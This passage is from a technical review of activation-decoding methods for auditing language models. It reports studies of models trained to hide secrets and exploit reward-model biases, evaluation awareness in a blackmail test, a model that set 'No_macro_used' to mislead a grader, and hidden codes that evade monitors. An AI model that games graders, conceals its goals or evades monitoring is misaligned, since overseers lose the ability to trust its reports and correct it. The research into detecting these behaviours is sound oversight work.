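A frozen decoder also processes an activation differently from the target, so it may not read it as the target would. In the target, an activation from layer 19 goes on to layer 20, surrounded by the activations of the other tokens in the same text. In the decoder, the same vector enters at the bottom, where the model normally receives a word embedding, and passes through the first 19 layers a second time in the middle of an unrelated question, which never happens in the target's ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got nonsense from an exact copy of their target under these conditions, and the near-zero recall of untrained injection on topic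 vectors suggests much the same. With the trained mapping, the input becomes $\alpha h + b$, which is neither a word embedding nor an activation that the target ever produced. Identical weights give the decoder the target's knowledge and abilities but don't guarantee that it uses the activation as the target does, and whatever privileged access the target has may well depend on that use.

On this view, both approaches adapt to an unnatural input, one by training the input mapping and the other by training the decoder. Compromises are possible. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train on the same kind of labelled features but inject the vector at an intermediate layer, where it already has its usual meaning, and fine-tune only the layers above. Pepper and colleagues left combining a trained mapping with a fine-tuned decoder to future work. *Universal Activation Verbalizer*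 describes a method that does this, first training a mapping into a frozen decoder and then training the mapping together with LoRA matrices in the decoder.

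## The case for fine-tuning the decoder on questions and answers

Pepper and colleagues trained their mapping on one fixed request, for the meaning of "X". Someone auditing a model usually has a more specific question, such as whether the model has inferred the user's gender, and needs a decoder that can take the question along with the vector. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt fine-tuned such a decoder in *LatentQA* (2026, first released in December 2024). They use the name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and other researchers now use it for the method too.

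### Answers taken from hidden instructions

Fine-tuning needs correct answers, and nobody knows the correct answer to an open question about an arbitrary activation. Pan and colleagues therefore build training examples for which they know the answer. Each example begins with an instruction, the *control*, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary request, the *stimulus*, such as "What color is the sky?" Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the target model's activations on the stimulus also contain some information about the control. OpenAI's o1-preview then writes questions and answers about the behaviour that the control should produce, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".

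The decoder starts as a copy of the target model and receives the activations together with the question. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss that Pepper and colleagues use to train their mapping, but it updates LoRA matrices inside the decoder.

In early experiments the decoder often failed to generalise, and Pan and colleagues changed the data to prevent a shortcut. The residual stream at each position still contains traces of the token there, so a decoder that receives the activations over "pirate" can identify the word from them. They therefore withheld the control's activations in part of the data and supplied only those over the stimulus. The final set has 16,732 examples: 4,670 with goals, 3,359 with personas, and 8,703 in which the control supplies information that the questions are about.

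They take activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inject them at the start of the decoder, a combination they chose after trying many others. They argue that middle layers carry the richest meaning and that early injection leaves the decoder the most layers for processing the vector. The mismatch between the two layers made injection into a frozen decoder fragile, but it matters less here because the decoder learns to handle it.

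In their main test, the system prompt, which the user does not see, tells the target model to pretend to be a famous person. The decoder receives only the activations over the user's message, and GPT-4 then matches the decoder's answer to a list of 25 names. The user messages are the same for every persona, so their wording cannot reveal the name. On a list of only scientists, the decoder beat SelfIE by 77 percentage points. It also beat GPT-4 by 19 points, although GPT-4 could read the whole conversation, including the target's replies. In one case the replies hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the decoder correctly identified Shannon. Accuracy on the scientists rose with model size, from 12% with a 1B model to 88% with 3B and 92% with 8B.

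Pan and colleagues also asked the decoder for facts about a person or thing named in the text, such as a country's currency. Averaged over six kinds of question, the decoder got 70% right, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for untrained injection. The probes did better only on questions about the positions athletes play. These scores are weaker evidence than the persona test that the decoder reads its answers from the activation, because a decoder that recognises "Italy" there can supply "the euro" from memory.

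A LatentQA decoder can also be used to steer the target model. Since the probability of an answer depends smoothly on the activations, one can compute which change in the activations would make a chosen answer more likely, then adjust the target's weights to move the activations that way. Using the answer "Be an unbiased person", Pan and colleagues reduced the share of sentence pairs in which the target favoured the stereotyped version from 64.3% to 60.9%. They treat such results as evidence that the decoder has not hallucinated its answers, since a decoder that misrepresented a concept could hardly steer a model towards it. This is a reasonable argument for the concepts they tried, but it doesn't show that any particular answer is correct.

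### The activation oracle's prompt and injection

Barez and colleagues list generalisation beyond the training data among LatentQA's technical challenges. Pan and colleagues trained their decoder on three kinds of control, and other early decoders were even narrower. A year later, Karvonen and colleagues used the same idea with far more varied training data, hoping for a decoder that would answer almost any question. They called it an *activation oracle*.

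The oracle uses the injection described earlier, which adds a rescaled activation at each placeholder after the oracle's second layer. The prompt also states which layer of the target the activations came from. For three activations from layer 18, the prompt consists of "Layer 18:", three placeholders (in practice, question marks) and the question.

Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, that activation grew 20-fold during training with injection after the first layer and 100,000-fold after the second, so they switched to addition. Perhaps this happened because replacement discards that activation, leaving little in the training loss to hold its size down. With addition, the original vector $h$ stays in the sum. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the injected vector $v$, the result has length

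$$\left\lVert h + \lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right\rVert = \lVert h\rVert\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}\ \le\ 2\lVert h\rVert,$$

so the injection can at most double the length, whatever layer or model $v$ came from. Addition is not essential, however. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers replaced the activation after the first layer with a vector of fixed length and fine-tuned all the weights, and that oracle worked as well.

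### A million training examples

The training set mixes three tasks.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions, from Pan and colleagues | 64,000 | An answer about the assistant's instructions or persona |
| Classification, from seven existing datasets | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the activations |

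Context prediction needs no labels because the text itself contains the answers, so it can be scaled up like the next-word prediction used to pretrain language models. The oracle never has to predict the tokens the activations came from, only tokens around them, so it has to use what the activations encode about the surrounding text.

Some details of the classification data affect how well the oracle generalises. Karvonen and colleagues take the activations from a random position, one to five tokens before the end of the text, because a fixed position gave brittle results. Two thirds of these examples contain only one activation, because an oracle given activations for the whole text could often reconstruct the words and classify those instead.

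Training took 10 hours on an H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on a slightly newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. LoRA also reduces memory use, because the target and the oracle share one copy of the large weights. The researchers switch the LoRA matrices off to run the model as the target and collect its activations, then switch them on to run it as the oracle.

They also tried training on SAE features, which are standard in the frozen approach. They produced about 45,000 feature descriptions that scored well, for roughly $1,000, and turned them into yes/no questions. In a separate task, they trained the oracle to predict the passages on which a feature is strongest. The oracle became much better at describing features but hardly improved on the auditing tests below, and sometimes got slightly worse, so they left this data out. Learning to describe clean directions evidently does not automatically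 make the oracle better at answering questions about ordinary activations.

### Four audits

The main tests imitate an audit. The auditor must find out what knowledge or habit a model has been fine-tuned to have but does not reveal when asked. The oracle was trained only on activations from the model before this fine-tuning.

Three of the tests use models built by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who had already tried a range of interpretability tools and prompting techniques on them. In each test, the auditor asks the target for its secret, receives an evasive answer, and passes the target's activations to the oracle with a direct question.

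In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The word does not appear in the fine-tuning data either. The target receives the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the oracle must name the word. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, a variant of the logit lens. Guessing would score close to zero, so the oracle clearly extracts some information about the word, though it usually fails to name it.

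The side-constraint test hides an instruction in the prompt by encoding it in base64, which represents text as strings of letters and digits. Llama-3.3-70B has learned to decode the instruction and follow it without disclosing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best interpretability method. This is the only audit in which a simpler approach beat the oracle. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, prompting alone can get the target model to reveal the instruction, without access to its activations.

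In the user-gender test, Gemma-2-9B has been trained to answer as if the user were a man or a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the correct gender 97% of the time, again beating the earlier interpretability methods.

These scores depend on which activations the auditor selects. Karvonen and colleagues normally supply activations from the whole prompt, but on Taboo a single activation works better, taken at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For a decoder trained only on the system-prompt questions, switching to this activation raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%, a gain as large as the oracle's lead over the logit lens. The researchers point out that an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't score different positions to find the best one.

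The fourth audit tests for harmful fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on risky financial advice, dangerous extreme sports and bad medical advice. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, which makes the change harder to detect. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the oracle describe the difference. GPT-5 read ten such descriptions, in some runs also questioned both models, and then gave a hypothesis about the topic of the fine-tuning. A grader scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

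The oracle and a specialised method called the Activation Difference Lens both averaged about 2, slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models. The lens needs about 100 trial runs to find a good steering strength for each task, while the oracle needed none, even though it had never trained on differences between activations.

A score of 2 means that the auditor named the subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a higher score may be impossible, since only one of the six models clearly misbehaved outside its subject. But under their rubric an auditor could score 4 just by naming the subject and saying that something about it was unsafe, and by their account the models still gave bad advice within their subjects. So the oracle can direct an auditor to the right subject, but the auditor must still discover the harm.

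### What the extra training tasks added

Karvonen and colleagues added the training tasks one at a time to measure the effect of each. They compared an untrained decoder with decoders trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on all three tasks. The decoder trained on all three was best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

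Adding tasks also added examples, so a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B held the number of examples fixed. Two decoders each trained on 400,000 examples, but for one of them, 60% of the examples were about predicting neighbouring tokens. That decoder did better on most tests, even though it trained on far fewer questions and answers. Increasing the same mixture from 400,000 to a million examples improved results further, so variety and quantity both contribute.

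Adding the other training tasks helped some models more than others. On Gemma and Llama, a decoder trained only on the system-prompt questions matched the best earlier interpretability methods on the secret-keeping tests, but on Qwen3-8B such a decoder did poorly until the other tasks were added. The narrowly trained decoder was also sensitive to training settings. On user gender, it scored 91% with its best learning rate and only 65% with the next best, whereas a decoder trained on the full mixture scored similarly over a wide range of learning rates. Even with the extra data, the open models' decoders reached only about 14% on PersonaQA, where the answers are invented biographical facts that exist only in the target model's weights.

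### Improving the recipe

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to address two common complaints about oracles: they invent details, and their answers are often too vague to be wrong. They blame part of this on the LatentQA data, whose questions ask for details of a long prompt even though the activations may not contain them. A decoder trained to answer such questions learns to guess. The questions are also about what a user wrote rather than the target's own reasoning.

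The replacement starts from the target's written reasoning on a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on it, because the target may already be heading towards its next step. This rewards the decoder for reading the activations rather than reconstructing the text.

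Bauer and colleagues made three other changes. They supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25 of Qwen3-8B's 36, where Karvonen and colleagues had picked one layer at random from three depths. They replaced web text with *on-policy* text, which the target itself generated. Because the target produces the next words of its own reasoning, its activations should hold more about them than about the next words of a web page written by a human. Finally, they doubled the injection strength.

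AObench, a set of eleven tests, was built to measure the effects. In some tests, the oracle must predict whether the model is about to backtrack, recover a number from an arithmetic problem, or detect that a puzzle lacks a necessary fact. One particularly useful test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different text, and checks whether its answer changes. Scores are adjusted so that guessing counts as zero.

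| Change, tested separately | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|
| New questions and answers | 0.066 |
| Five neighbouring layers | about 0.05 |
| On-policy text | 0.030 |
| Double injection strength | Small |

The four changes together raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. Using a single layer 62% of the way through the model, instead of one halfway through, gave half of the layer gain. Stronger injection barely affected the total, but it raised the score for avoiding invented content from 79% to 85%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain from a very low start. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

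The number of positions matters too. When asked why the target was about to backtrack, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B, which was given the full text and the same question, at about 20 activations and beat it at 50. Information about backtracking is probably spread over many tokens, so tests that supply a single activation may underrate oracles.

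Some reports of poor performance also come from how people score the answers. When asked whether a reply was sycophantic, the original oracle nearly always answered "No", and its accuracy was 50%. Yet it gave "Yes" a relatively higher probability when the reply was sycophantic. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The oracle's probabilities therefore contained information about sycophancy that its answers didn't show. A user would have to look at the token probabilities to find it, which removes some of the appeal of getting an answer in plain words.

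When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, which may point to a limit on how well oracles can perform. A probe takes much less compute to train and run, so there is little reason to use an oracle for a single yes/no property that someone has already labelled. Bauer and colleagues expect the next large gain to come from a better task for the label-free part of training, and their preferred candidate is the natural language autoencoder.

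### Putting a list of concepts in between

An oracle's answer does not come with any account of what in the activation produced it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, published in the same month as the activation oracle paper, addressed this with a bottleneck. An encoder first turns each activation $a$ into a short list of active concepts, and the decoder receives only these:

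$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big).$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly each of 32,768 concepts is present, TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result into a vector the decoder can take as input. The encoder has no access to the question, so the decoder has to answer any question about an activation from the same 16 concepts.

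In the first stage of training, the encoder and decoder learn together, without labels, to predict 16 tokens of web text from the activations of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, over the previous 16. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target has assumed about its user, such as marital status. On two attributes held out from training, age and gender, the decoder matched a LatentQA decoder that had the full activations, provided the first stage had used at least 36 million tokens.

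The bottleneck had mixed effects on harder problems. One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to say what the assistant was thinking about. For a jailbreak framed as a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts recognised the harmful action half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For another jailbreak, removing the bottleneck after training more than tripled the score. Even so, a decoder trained with the bottleneck and tested without it generally beat the LatentQA decoder, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same text and questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer concepts during training.

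The list of concepts lets a user check surprising answers. When Llama refuses a harmful request, its refusal normally mentions the user's safety. The decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time when it was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The agreement between the answers and the label is weaker than it looks, because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, and the question's wording invites an answer about self-protection.

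A second case is more convincing. Llama often gives 9.11 as greater than 9.9, and the decoder attributed this error to thoughts of times and dates in about 30% of its answers. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had already traced the error to neurons related to dates and corrected it by suppressing them. That intervention on the target model is much stronger evidence for the decoder's explanation than agreement between two readings of the same activation.

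### Any question, and targets outside the training data

The best argument for this approach is that the user of an oracle can ask about a new property by writing a sentence, while a probe needs labelled examples for each one. Anthropic's summary describes oracles as probes "on demand". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle trained with the original recipe to test whether a model thinks it is being evaluated. The question is posed with "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever word comes last, and the probabilities of the two answers are compared.

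The other main strength of these oracles is that they transfer to fine-tuned targets, so an auditor can train one once on a public model and then use it on any number of modified versions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that when the oracle and the target are both LoRA fine-tunes of the same model, they share all their weights except the small added matrices, so their activations should have nearly the same format. However, each audited model had been trained to have one narrow behavior, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that realistic training changes a model in many more ways.

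Bauer and colleagues list training the oracle on the fine-tuned target's own activations as a promising direction, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares oracles trained on identical questions, with activations from either the original Qwen3-8B or versions fine-tuned to play Taboo, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

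None of this shows that the training has to reach deep into the decoder. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with untrained injection, but a frozen decoder with a trained input mapping was not among their baselines. A forum post, *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, describes a much lighter form of training. Its author left Qwen3-8B's weight matrices alone and trained only constant vectors, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step in each of 36 layers. That makes

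$$36 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \approx 295{,}000$$

trained numbers, about a six-hundredth of the oracle's 175 million, and the results were far better than the author had expected. Such a decoder is not strictly frozen, but constant vectors have little room to store associations between particular activations and particular answers. If the finding holds up, most of an oracle's skill is already present in the original model, and training mainly brings it out. That would fit Pepper and colleagues' result that a single bias vector accounts for most of their gain.

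This flexibility has drawbacks, some of which Anthropic's summary lists. An oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, and each answer takes more computation than producing the activation did. An oracle may also make inferences that the target didn't. Suppose the target's activations encode several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities might draw that conclusion itself and attribute it to the target. Oracles also tend to answer even when the activations provide little evidence, because they weren't trained to express doubt.

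In practice, oracles may add little to what an investigator can learn from the conversation itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use, such as a coding mistake, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt and sampling new replies. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and had it predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the suspected cause, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never linked the two as cause and effect.

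This result is consistent with the audits, where the secret was deliberately kept out of the target's replies, but it suggests that the advantage is confined to cases of that kind. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, released in November 2026, also suggests this. It compares ways of detecting sycophancy, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B. An activation oracle reached an average AUROC of 0.796, slightly above asking the model directly (0.776) and below a stronger outside model that read the transcript (0.828). The best method, at 0.907, was an "observer", the same model fine-tuned with LoRA to answer questions about its own conversations. The observer is also trained on questions and answers, but it needs no injected activations, because the question follows the conversation and ordinary attention gives the model access to its activations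 at every layer and token.

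## The case for fine-tuning the decoder by reconstruction

Pepper and colleagues' mapping learns from feature labels, and activation oracles learn mostly from questions with known answers. Both require someone to already know a good deal about what the training activations contain. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that avoids this requirement. They have the decoder describe an activation, have a second model rebuild the activation from the description alone, and reward the decoder when the copy is close to the original. They call the pair of models a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code, and here the code is a few paragraphs of English.

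### From vector to text and back

The decoder, which the paper calls the activation verbaliser, has the same architecture as the target. Its prompt asks for four or five text snippets on the meaning of a vector and contains one placeholder token. The activation $h$, rescaled to a fixed length, replaces the placeholder's embedding. In informal tests, a learned affine mapping did slightly better. The decoder then writes a description $z$ of under 500 tokens.

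The second model, the *reconstructor* $R$, is a copy of the target cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine function turns its activation at the last token into an estimate $R(z)$. It never receives $h$ or the original text. Both models train to minimise the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2,$$

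where $D$ is the decoder. Since the size of this error means little by itself, the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. The reconstructor returns $(0.96, 0.28)$ for the first and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the second. Its squared errors are $0.04^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.08$ and $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$, with a mean of 0.24, so

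$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.24}{0.5} = 0.52.$$

The score doesn't show that the first description worked much better than the second. It also compares vectors rather than claims, a point Šekrst and Geld (2026) emphasise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of what the decoder wrote is true.

### Training the two models

An untouched copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives a mid-layer activation in place of a word. In early runs that started from such copies, the text sometimes became garbled even as the FVE rose, so the reconstructor was learning to use text that no human could read.

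The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, take the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the truncated text. The decoder learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the pair usually explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

From then on, training needs no summaries. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression, with the decoder's descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The decoder's weights affect the error only through the words it samples, and no gradient passes through the sampling, so the decoder trains by reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation, score each by its negative squared error, and train the decoder to make the above-average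 ones more likely. Both updates use the same batch, and the decoder's update holds the reconstructor fixed.

A penalty keeps the text readable. Leaving out some details of how the reward is scaled, the decoder maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\,D_0(\cdot\mid h)\big),$$

where $D_0$ is the decoder as it stood after the warm start. The KL term measures how far the decoder's word probabilities have moved from those of $D_0$. Gibberish is very improbable under $D_0$, so the decoder pays for it even when the reconstructor can use it. The weight $\beta$ can be small: Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use 0.01.

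The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate finished training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Others have reached similar values with the published recipe. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.75 on three open models, and *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the developer ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

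Training and running an NLA both take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 GPU-hours, although they trained only LoRA matrices. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts beyond about that length.

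Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over windows of up to 256 tokens and describing each average. This works when the information is spread over a passage. For example, wider windows produced descriptions that better revealed when a model had invented a fact, until the window was longer than the invented passage. But the secret word in the Taboo test, which shows up mainly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, was revealed less often as the window widened.

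### No labels and no leading question

Reconstruction needs no labels, so any activation from any text can serve as training data. This removes the limit that Pan and colleagues worked around with hidden instructions. The decoder also works without being asked a question. An auditor who asks an oracle whether the model inferred that the user was Russian suggests an answer, and the oracle may confirm it because it sounds plausible. An NLA gets no such hint, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to its output when it mentions Russian. Their own oracles were sensitive to how questions were worded, with simple rewordings changing scores by up to 10% in either direction.

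The Russian example comes from an investigation of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka". Both results suggest that the word didn't cause the switch. In all five transcripts the researchers examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the switch and hardly ever named another foreign one.

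This pattern led them to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. This is probably the paper's most convincing case study, because the search could easily have found nothing and didn't depend on the NLA being right. It also shows why an open description is useful, since it's hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle's user to the same idea.

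### Editing a description

If a description captures something the target uses, then changing the description should lead to a change in the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break between them already mentions a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference $\Delta$ to the target's activation at the line break:

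$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

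A vector built from a text full of mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt hints that even numbers earn a reward, the user asks for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even one. The researchers edited descriptions at a single token so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". The edit didn't supply any number as an answer, but the resulting vector made odd answers more common and was more effective than a random vector. However, the original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

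Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. Also, once the decoder has supplied a text to edit, the experiment depends only on the reconstructor, which has to turn the words "mouse" and "rabbit" into vectors that the target can use. It could do that even if the decoder's original description had been a lucky guess. The edits are therefore good evidence that the reconstructor has learned which activations correspond to which words, but weaker evidence that any given description is true.

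### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them as tests and changes its behaviour. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, and the NLA might reveal this suspicion when they don't. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it, along with a secret it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to use blackmail and didn't mention a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

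Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by taking 50 random tokens from a response, describing the activation at each one, and counting the transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness in any of the descriptions. Nobody can observe what the target believes, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell with it.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but under 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude. The researchers next added or subtracted a vector that separates prompts about being tested from matched control prompts. Adding it raised the measure and subtracting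 it lowered it on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several differences were within noise.

These are three fairly different checks, and the measure moved the right way each time. The percentages themselves need care, because one description in 50 is enough. If descriptions were independent and each had a chance $p$ of being graded as aware, a rate of 26% would require only

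$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.26)^{1/50} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The measure also missed awareness that the model stated openly. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model voiced its suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

It's also unclear what the measure tracks. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only encoded an artificial prompt or a benchmark's formatting would respond to all three changes in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions sometimes include the benchmark's name, which could mean the model recognised a familiar format without concluding anything about being watched.

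Auditors at Anthropic already use NLAs for related questions. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention similar findings from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the reply referred to grading.

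### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The most demanding test is a full investigation of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 must do more than notice a behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes. It succeeds only if it discovers that the model has learned of these preferences as documented biases of reward models.

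In earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their sparse autoencoder on generic text. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data, while agents without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found this described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias.

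That is a clear improvement, but about six investigations in seven still failed. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, and mainly helped them connect the behaviours to their common cause. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them. Agents that could search data from every training stage looked mainly at the later stages, which didn't contain the documents, and the NLA raised their win rate.

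The result is harder to interpret because the researchers started the NLA from the misaligned model, so the decoder's weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. When the decoder mentions reward-model biases, it may be drawing on the activation or on that knowledge. An activation that encodes only an unexpected ingredient could be enough to make the decoder mention these biases. In Karvonen and colleagues' audits, by contrast, the oracle started from a model without the secret.

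Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If the decoder's weights alone had supplied the phrase, the layer should have mattered less. The obvious control is to train an NLA on the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the misaligned version. This looks feasible because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of their target. The source of the phrase may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model's activations represented the biases while it wrote the recipe.

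### Codes that only the reconstructor can read

The squared error doesn't require the words of a description to have their usual meanings. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the decoder swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructed vectors, and therefore the FVE, stay the same, but a human reader would misunderstand every description that contains either word.

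Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor received them. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The French test is perhaps the most informative, since a private meaning attached to an English word probably wouldn't survive translation. Removing contradictions and condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but both also delete information, so the larger drops don't show whether there was a code. They found little evidence of one but expect that enough training would produce it.

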